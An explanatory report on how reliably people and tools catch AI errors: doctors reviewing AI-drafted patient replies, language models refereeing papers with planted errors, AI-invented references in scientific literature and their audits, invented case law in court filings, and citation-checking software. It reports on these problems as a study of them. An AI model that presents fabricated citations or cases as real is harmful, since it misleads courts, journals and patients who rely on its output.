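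Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unedited. On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Most of the doctors still trusted the drafts and considered the tool safe, so they had little reason to think they were missing errors.

Doctors missed two-thirds of the errors but sent only about 40% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts and left the error in. A clinic's records would show those drafts as reviewed and revised, so counting edits would overestimate how often doctors caught the errors.

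The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies. Doctors who know a patient might notice more errors, but doctors in a busy clinic have less time for each message than they do in a simulation.

### Language models as referees

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, gave a similar test to two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to the AI conference ICLR. Each error contradicted something else in the paper, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When told to compare claims with the results, tables and figures, they found 22.2%.

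Detection rates varied widely with the kind of error. In ordinary reviews without figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the numbers that contradicted a table or another passage. Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither model found any of the statements that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed that it rose.

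Access to the figures made the models worse at finding errors but raised the scores they gave. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures the model hadn't seen. The models also rated nearly everything highly. Their average score for each group of papers was between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, while human referees averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances.

Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them, which could have favored its own reviews. Human judgments matched 92% of the 63 verdicts checked. The more important limitation is that both models are well behind the best available in 2026.

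*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 altered papers from a leading machine-learning conference, adding to each a mistake that undermined one of its main claims. The final set has 713 altered papers. Five models then each read every paper and listed up to ten passages that seemed seriously wrong, with the worst first.

GPT-5 did best of the five models. Its list included the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but the first passage on the list was the right one in only 9.0%. It listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to check roughly 22 passages for every planted error found. Some of the other 21 could be real mistakes already in the papers, which Xi and colleagues didn't count. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 came second, finding 35.2% of the planted errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%.

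The researchers deliberately made the test hard. Each model planted errors in papers, and the researchers first removed any that the model judged too easy. They then told a new copy of the same model that the paper contained an error, asked it to find the error, and discarded any it found. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 planted and 39% of those Gemini planted remained. The discarded errors show which types each model could find in the papers it had altered.

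| Type of planted error | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or proof | 61% | 53% |
| Faulty assumption | 44% | 63% |
| Wrong or incomplete analysis | 33% | 34% |
| Implementation | 33% | 39% |

Both models did better with proofs and assumptions than with analysis and implementation. The columns can't show which model is the better checker, since each searched only for its own errors, and the GPT-5 figure for implementation is based on only 74 cases.

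GPT-5 later found 31% of its own errors in the final set, though an earlier copy had missed all of them. The scoring was more lenient the second time and the format of the papers had changed, but some of the gain probably came just from reading the papers again. All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones, so 39.1% is weak evidence of how well the best checkers now perform.

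### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error can be easier to find than a natural one because the rest of the text still contradicts it. Alharbi deliberately kept the contradicting evidence in each manuscript. An author who misunderstands a method will usually repeat the mistake throughout the paper, so there is no contradiction to notice. The GPT-5 paper checker described earlier found 60% of the mistakes researchers had planted in their own papers, but it might find fewer of those authors make unknowingly.

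The errors in *FLAWS*, by contrast, tend to be harder to catch than natural ones. GPT-5's low score is its detection rate on errors chosen because a model had already missed them, while natural mistakes include many easier ones, such as a wrong total in a table. Xi and colleagues also had people check a sample of the planted errors, and found that 10% of those planted by Gemini and 3% of those planted by GPT-5 weren't valid errors.

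The two kinds of evidence roughly agree for human referees. Referees found 25% to 33% of the planted errors in the *BMJ* trials, and 26% of referee reports on papers that journals later retracted mentioned a problem related to the retraction. The match is partly luck, because the retraction study's scoring was lenient and its sample was selective, but it gives no reason to think that the trials were badly unrepresentative.

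On Wikipedia, by contrast, planted errors probably make editors look better at catching mistakes than they are. Every statement that Halavais and Magnus planted appeared on the list of recent changes, where volunteers were checking for bad edits. When a fact goes out of date or a journal retracts a cited source, there is no edit for them to inspect. Editors responded to about half of Magnus's statements within two days, but took years to correct a typical citation to a retracted paper.

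Many natural errors remain on Wikipedia. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reported on researchers who sampled facts from the English edition and used AI to help search for contradictions. At least 3.3% of the facts contradicted another fact on the site. One contradiction the researchers used as an example came from a dataset published in 2021 and was still on Wikipedia when The Signpost wrote about it.

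## AI-invented references in scientific papers

Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist, in scientific papers as well as in court filings. These invented references are the most direct way to measure how often people catch AI errors. Researchers don't have to plant them, and there is little room for disagreement about whether a cited work exists, because anyone can search for its title.

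Invented references are still silent errors. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one that an AI model produced during a 2025 study. It credits three psychologists with an article on single-session therapy in a well-known annual review. The first has published research on that subject and has written papers with the other two. The volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, an article's permanent identifier, begins like those of the journal's real articles but leads nowhere.

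### Counting them in 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) hold mainly preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and the researchers used a random tenth of its recent ones.

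The researchers extracted the title from each reference and looked it up in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited something that wasn't an academic work, or had a title the software had misread. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove references that were unlikely to be academic, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54%. They looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if they found a clear match or several papers that cited a work with the same title.

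Some of the references that still had no match were real works, such as articles that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they attributed the rise above that level to AI. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2022 and 14 had none in 2025, the estimate would be 4 invented references per 1,000, but this method can't identify which 4 of the 14 were invented.

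| Collection | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only one paper in ten.

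The method would overestimate the problem if something else had raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as authors citing more obscure works. But the share rose in all four collections, which cover different subjects and store their references in different formats. Within arXiv, it was higher in the subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as a match. An invented work can also pass as real once several papers have cited it. This risk is growing because Google Scholar lists more and more works that match no real publication and appear only because papers cite them.

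### What moderators and referees let through

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions with the help of software, but they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the share in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references passed moderation. The moderators probably blocked many of the others without noticing them, because they rejected the manuscripts for other flaws.

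Journals did no better with the papers they published. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Referees and editors may not have noticed the other 14.7% either, since authors often change their reference lists when revising. On the other hand, the figure leaves out any preprint that a journal rejected because of its references.

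Editors who look for invented references find many of them, and some journals reject papers for this reason. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She had started looking for them only in 2025. Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker to publishers, reports that it flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. Its chief executive has an interest in that comparison, and journals reject many weak papers for other reasons, which could explain part of the difference.

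Ordinary referees mostly don't catch invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three leading computational linguistics conferences, including their workshops. Software flagged references that matched no known title, and the researchers checked the flagged papers by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 (2.6% of that year's papers). These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences.

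Reviewers in a field that studies language models had accepted all of these papers. The median paper had 39 references, and in about two-thirds of the affected papers the software flagged only one or two. Sakai and colleagues think that only someone who knows the cited work well is likely to notice a fake among so many real references. Reviewers often have to judge papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time.

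Invented references can be hard to recognize even for people who are looking for them. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references from papers on computing education and confirmed 30 invented ones in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Of the 30, 13 were entirely made up. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some false authors, and would probably have passed a check of titles alone. If that proportion is typical, Zhao and colleagues may have missed more than half of the references with invented details.

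### The audit in *The Lancet*

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in May, is the largest audit of what happens after publication. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers that PubMed Central had made available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The researchers checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one paper in a database of medical research. Software compared each reference with the record for its number and flagged mismatches. An AI model then removed those that were only formatting differences, and the researchers searched four databases for the remaining references. They classified a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them.

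A review found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. In one, a 2025 article on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references didn't exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), each fake was tailored to the article's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. The researchers could not determine how many of the 4,046 came from AI and how many from paper mills or deliberate fraud.

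Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them, and the researchers used the results to estimate a precision of 91%. This means about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references were probably invented. The researchers did not estimate what share of all invented references the software found.

The audit probably missed most of the fabricated references. The researchers excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. Their software could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried a false identifier or one that belonged to another paper. They counted 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for PubMed Central implies about 1,400 per 10,000 papers in August 2025, or 27 times as many.

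A third audit produced an estimate between the other two. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, covering all subjects and five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65. That is 1.6% of the sample, or more than 110,000 publications if the same rate applies to all scholarly work from that year. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in one in 458 papers from 2025, or 0.2%. If the two higher estimates are right, their check found roughly 4% to 13% of the affected papers. The comparison is crude because the audits covered different papers and defined the error differently.

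### Testing the 98.4%

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. They had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with about 45. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that most people assume someone is checking.

False alarms make little difference to this figure. If 9% of the flagged papers had nothing wrong with them, publishers had acted on 45 of the about 2,560 remaining papers, or 1.8%. A more serious objection is that most of the papers were recent, so publishers may still act on some of them (right-censoring). Assuming that papers entered the collection at a steady pace, the table estimates their ages from the yearly rates that Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical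 Literature* (2026) also reports. The article gives no rate for 2024, so that row contains the papers left after subtracting the other years from the total.

| Year of publication | Papers affected | Estimated number | Age when the audit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 280 | 26 to 38 months |
| 2024 | | 430 | 14 to 26 months |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1,720 | 2 to 14 months |
| 2026 (seven weeks) | 1 in 277 | 380 | Under 2 months |

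Three-quarters of the papers had been out for less than 14 months, while the median retraction takes about 21 months. Publishers may therefore still correct some of the 98.4%.

But the papers' age doesn't explain such a low number either. If publishers were going to act on every one of these papers, as quickly as journals have retracted papers in the past, they would have dealt with about a quarter of them, or roughly 700, by February 2026. They had dealt with 45, about one-fifteenth as many. If the usual speed applies, publishers are on course to act on about 7% of the papers. This projection could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the record of past delays includes mass retractions and leaves out cases that are still open.

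A simpler test doesn't depend on past delays. Even if all 45 papers that publishers acted on were from 2023, they would be only 16% of the estimated 280 from that year, so at least five in six of the oldest papers had gone more than two years without a correction.

Readers may have noticed more invented references than publishers acted on. Journals had responded to about a fifth of the suspect papers on PubPeer. If they respond to reports of invented references at the same rate, people had reported about 7% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. The share of papers in which someone noticed a fake would be higher if some readers told nobody, but there is no record of how many did.

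### From submission to correction

Multiplying the three survival rates gives a rough picture of the whole process:

0.788 × 0.853 × 0.984 ≈ 0.66

Of 1,000 invented references in submitted manuscripts, moderators would block 212 and another 116 would disappear before journal publication. After publication, publishers would deal with 11 of the remaining 672, leaving 661. Almost all of the reduction would therefore happen before publication.

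This is only an illustration, because no set of references went through all three stages. The first rate comes from arXiv, the second from biology preprints and the third from biomedical papers, most of which were never preprints on either site. The third rate is also a share of papers, while the other two are shares of references. It will fall as publishers resolve more cases. An author can also post a manuscript elsewhere after arXiv rejects it.

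### Who noticed

On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary on immune tissue in the aging brain, which it retracted 280 days later, on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault?") that most of the commentary's dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary's two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and they did not check the result. They had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal doesn't allow.

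According to the retraction notice, the editors became aware of citations they could not verify. This could mean that an editor noticed the problem or that a reader wrote in.

In September 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a paper on biased algorithms in the drug industry. It retracted the paper about eight months later, on 28 May 2026. The only author was a high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. In its notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026), the journal said it had "investigated concerns" about the references, but it too did not say who had raised them. It also cited evidence of manipulated peer review, so the paper may not have been honestly reviewed before publication.

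The same journal retracted another paper with invented references in July 2026. This time the discovery clearly came from outside the journal. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) reports that an article in a rival journal, *Bioethics*, had exposed the references.

In other cases where the finder is known, that person was also outside the journal. A reader discovered fake references in a paper on whistleblowing, and a librarian found that 12 of 14 references in another article didn't exist. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognize the title of the cited work. He reported it on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected the reference in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had checked all the references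 ChatGPT suggested, but a corrupted one had slipped in during drafting.

Cabanac could recognize the error without any research, as someone misquoted in a newspaper could, and he also studies fabricated papers for a living. Many invented references have nobody like him to object to them. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in invented references were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. Those who did match had published 69% more than authors named in comparable real references, and someone who is cited every day may not look at each citation alert.

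Journals seldom tell scholars that a paper has falsely cited them. When *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted a paper in 2026, its editor emailed all six scholars the paper had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, was surprised. "I suspect that most hallucinated citations are never discovered," she said in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

The two retractions took eight or nine months, faster than the usual 21. But invented references became common only around mid-2024, so any that take three or four years to catch can't have been caught yet.

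### Automated reference checks

Software can check every reference in a paper before a referee sees it. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
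|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

The best tools caught nearly all the faulty references in the test, which is far better than referees do. But they also raise false alarms, and these would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where far fewer references are faulty than the nearly one third in the test. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, a journal with 100 submissions of 40 references each would receive about 11 invented references among the 4,000. RefChecker would catch nearly all of them, but if it also flagged half of the real references, as it did in the test, an editor would have to check about 2,000 false alarms.

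That is probably too pessimistic, since the real references came from only three documents and some tools had trouble reading the files. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the AI conference ICLR and flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for people to check. Editors can also concentrate on papers with several flags. In the computational linguistics audit, 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with about three-quarters of those with four or more. But most of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so editors who checked only papers with more flags would miss them.

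Many false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the cited paper. Of these, 229 were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the publisher's electronic record.

Publishers have started to use such checks anyway. Badalova and Mayr note that the organizers of the computational linguistics conference ACL checked the final versions of accepted papers in 2026 and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent works. Referees had already approved those papers. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals also screen references automatically and had found no invented ones in their published papers, while PLoS was still looking for a suitable system.

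### Whether the problem is receding

Newer models invent far fewer references. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) class this finding as expired in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely produced fake citations, though some other models still did.

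The published record doesn't show a decline yet. Topaz and colleagues found 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the first seven weeks of 2026, a higher rate than in any earlier period. But papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so researchers publishing then had mostly used models from mid-2025 or earlier. If Queen and Zou's results hold in researchers' actual work, the rate should fall in papers published from late 2026 on. It may fall slowly, because some people will keep using older or cheaper models and others will copy invented references from published papers.

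Better models also won't correct the invented references already published. Publishers could find many of them by running a reference checker over their back catalogs, as Topaz and colleagues recommend.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A reference can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the statement it's cited for. Every tool in the table above would pass such a reference, because a search for the title finds the paper. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented references, and note that reliable ways to detect it are still being developed.

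People wrote misleading citations long before they had language models. Reviews of medical journals have found errors of some kind in about one in four references, according to CIDRAP. The baseline method works much less well for misleading citations than for invented references, which were so rare before 2023 that even a small rise stands out. A few extra misleading citations would be hard to detect among the many that human authors already produce.

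Checking for this error also takes much longer. Someone can look up 40 titles in under an hour, but reading 40 papers closely enough to judge whether each supports the claim it's cited for could take days. Cabanac noticed the false citation only because he didn't recognize the title. If the dental paper had cited his real preprint for a claim it didn't support, the alert would have looked normal, and he would have had to read the dental paper to find the mistake.

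## AI-invented case law in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent these decisions, as they do scientific references. Courts seem better placed than journals to catch invented citations. The opposing side gains by showing that a cited case doesn't exist, and it usually has to answer the filing within weeks. The judge can demand an explanation at once, fine the lawyer or throw out the claim. These advantages clearly speed up corrections, but it is much harder to tell whether they raise the share of invented cases that anyone catches.

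### Charlotin's database

Most of the evidence comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions around the world kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar. It listed 1,455 matters in May 2026. According to *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026), it listed 2,203 by October, 1,264 of them from 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list that month and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves had filed the AI-invented material in 885 of these, and lawyers were involved in 587.

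Charlotin generally includes a matter only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and many that somebody did, such as when a lawyer quietly withdrew a brief after a call from the other side, or a judge ignored a strange citation and ruled on other grounds.

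The database has grown quickly, which could reflect more invented cases, more checking or more judges who write about the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether the free version of ChatGPT had become more reliable. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of its default model and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to check. The test didn't include models from 2026, some of which rarely invent scientific references.

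In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American entries involving lawyers, up to October 2025. 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Small firms may check their work less, but they may also get caught more often. A solo lawyer who sues a large company faces opposing lawyers who have paid legal databases and a client who can afford to have every citation read. The entries can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how many invented cases large firms have filed without anyone noticing.

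### Who notices first

Charlotin's database has no column for who noticed the error. The summaries of roughly 100 entries for November and December 2025 credit the opponent in four cases, the court in three and the filer in one, and the rest don't identify who noticed. These counts are far too small to show who usually notices first. Pfefferkorn's analysis and a Thomson Reuters search that found 22 cases in about a month of decisions also don't separate errors caught by opponents from those caught by courts.

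There is even less information on delays, since only one of the roughly 100 summaries gives a time. In that case, lawyers for the insurer Liberty Mutual corrected two false citations a week after filing them. The court later accepted that a person, not AI, had made the mistakes.

Opponents have good reason to look for AI errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes several cases in which judges made the lawyers at fault pay the people who had found the errors. In one, the Oregon Court of Appeals awarded just over $8,000. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

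The reward for catching these errors can be much larger than a fee. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute, one of Affable's briefs contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer for another company in the case asked Affable's lawyer to correct them and, when nothing happened, told the judge. Affable's lawyer then filed more AI-generated material. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on the merits.

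Opponents still miss errors that would help them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations. It gave none of the money to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently learned of the problem from the court. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes two more examples from June 2026. In one, about half of the cases cited in an appeal brief didn't exist or came from a different court than the one listed, and the government's lawyer hadn't raised the problem.

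The other example was an appeal by a woman who had tripped on a loose brick in New York. Her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. The judges noticed while preparing for the hearing and asked why the lawyers for the landowner and the city had not. The city's lawyer said she had focused on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

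Her answer suggests that opponents will miss some fake citations. They want to win the case, and if they can defeat an argument without looking up every authority, the extra reading only costs their client money. Some opponents can't check at all. In a Connecticut case from November 2025, the judge noted that the other party had no lawyer, so no adversary could alert the court to the fake citations.

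All three missed errors were found in appeal courts, perhaps because appeal judges have more time to read the cases cited in a brief. If so, similar errors in routine trial motions are more likely to go unnoticed. But these examples come from articles that urge lawyers to check each other's work, so they don't show how often opposing lawyers fail to check.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case began as an ordinary injury claim by Roberto Mata against the airline Avianca. His lawyers used ChatGPT to answer the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Their brief, filed on 1 March 2023, cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited.

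The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted what looked like copies, but ChatGPT had written those too. On 22 June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after being challenged. Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem within 14 days, but the public correction took nearly four months.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the decision. Invented law can enter legal databases this way, inside the real decisions that expose it. To deal with the risk, one publisher added a note to a Tennessee decision warning that some of the cases it cites don't exist, and removed the links to them.

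### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. According to Legal Cheek, opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found that the motion misquoted the bankruptcy code and cited a case that didn't exist. The partner in charge learned of the errors a week after the filing and wrote to the judge two days later.

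In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that its lawyers had to complete training before using AI, which included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody had followed this policy for the motion. The firm's separate citation review had also missed the AI errors, along with others that people appeared to have at least partly caused. The corrections covered 21 paragraphs of the motion.

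The firm then reread its other filings in the case and found more mistakes, including wrong page or paragraph numbers in sworn statements. It believed none of these came from AI. As with the invented book list, one obvious error gave people a reason to look for others.

Nine days from filing to public correction is much faster than the typical retraction, which takes about 21 months. But the motion was urgent, a lot of money was at stake and the opponent was another leading firm. Few filings get such close attention. Errors not caught in the first few weeks may never come to light, since hardly anyone has a reason to reread a brief once the judge has ruled.

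### When the judge misses it

If neither the opponent nor the judge notices an invented case, it can become part of the ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

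The wife got a new hearing only because she appealed, which many people can't afford to do. Colombia's supreme court also quashed a judge's order in November 2025 because the order contained false quotations from earlier cases, according to Charlotin's entry. A federal judge in Texas, quoted by UIC Law Library, warned that if lawyers don't flag false citations, the errors may "persist undetected" and lead to outcomes the law doesn't support.

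### How an audit could measure the detection rate

The detection rate for invented case law is unknown because the number of invented cases is unknown. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports that one commercial database contains roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023. Charlotin's 1,492 American entries therefore amount to about one in every 27,000 cases. The public record fits a true rate of either one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. At the first rate, 4,000 cases would contain invented law, and Charlotin's database would include 37% of them. At the second, it would include less than 4%.

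A random audit of filings could settle the question. Auditors would sample, say, 20,000 briefs filed in American trial courts at least a year earlier, so that opponents and judges had time to react. Software would look up every cited case. If it couldn't find one, a person would check paid legal databases and the records of the court that supposedly decided the case.

For each brief with an invented case, the auditors would then read the rest of the court file to see whether anyone had pointed it out and, if so, who did so first and after how many days. Suppose 100 briefs contained invented cases and someone had pointed this out within a year for 30 of them. The one-year detection rate would be 30%, with a plausible range from about 22% to 40%. If the auditors found only ten briefs with invented cases, they would need a larger sample.

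The audit should sample cases separately by whether each side had a lawyer, since this probably affects the result more than anything else. Court files omit private complaints, so the auditors should also ask the lawyers what they noticed, as Maier asked the people in news stories. They would also need to check some briefs from before 2022, because people get citations wrong too. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation mistakes in 245 appeal briefs lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021.

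The auditors' false alarms could easily outnumber errors this rare. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) withdrew its first version's claim that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated, after a check of the papers' source files put the rate at about 0.14%. The original method had misread or misclassified real references.

A court could measure how often opposing parties catch invented cases with less work. A clerk would check the citations in a random set of briefs before reading the other side's replies. If the clerk found 50 invented cases and opposing parties had pointed out 20 of them in their replies, they would have caught about 40%. This is the capture-recapture method again, and it works only if the clerk doesn't know what the opposing parties found.

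Some judges have ordered narrower audits. In December 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi removed a lawyer from a case over AI errors and required an audit of all the lawyer's past filings. The firm or lawyer had already admitted misusing AI in five other cases. Such an audit could show how many of one offender's errors opponents and judges had missed, but not how many they miss from a typical lawyer.

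### Testing automated citation checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could check citations for courts. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT and inserted errors into half of them. They then added 300 statements by language models about what real cases had decided, only 42 of which were correct. The resulting 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. They held back 390 excerpts for the test.

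Their checker was an AI agent that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, and read the decisions it found. With GPT-5, it caught 84.4% of the inserted errors, but its precision was only 40.8%, so most of its alarms were false. The researchers combined the two figures into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%. This F1 score is lower than the ordinary average of the two figures, 62.6%, because F1 penalizes a checker that does well on one measure and badly on the other. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a poor F1 score.

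The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8. It caught fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms, which gave it the best F1 score.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of inserted errors caught** | | |
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
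| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **Overall** | | |
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Both agents did worst with page numbers, largely because free databases often lack the official ones. The perfect score for nonexistent cases may overstate how easy they are to catch, because the researchers created them by citing series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a language model can invent citations that appear to come from real series. On the other hand, many altered quotations differed from the original by only a word or two, which makes them harder to spot than quotations invented from scratch.

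The agents also had only short excerpts to check, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the researchers' collection had more than 1,000. GPT-5 still ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating the same search.

### What false alarms would cost a court

Based on its scores, the GPT-5 agent caught about 265 errors and raised about 385 false alarms in the 390 test excerpts, or roughly 37 false alarms for every 100 correct citations. Claude Code raised about six per 100.

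Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs a year with 30 citations each, and ten of the briefs each cite three invented cases. At the same rates, the GPT-5 agent would find all 30 invented cases but would also raise about 11,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, a clerk would need around 1,850 hours to resolve them, or nearly a year of full-time work. Claude Code would miss about two of the invented cases and raise about 1,800 false alarms, which would take the clerk 300 hours.

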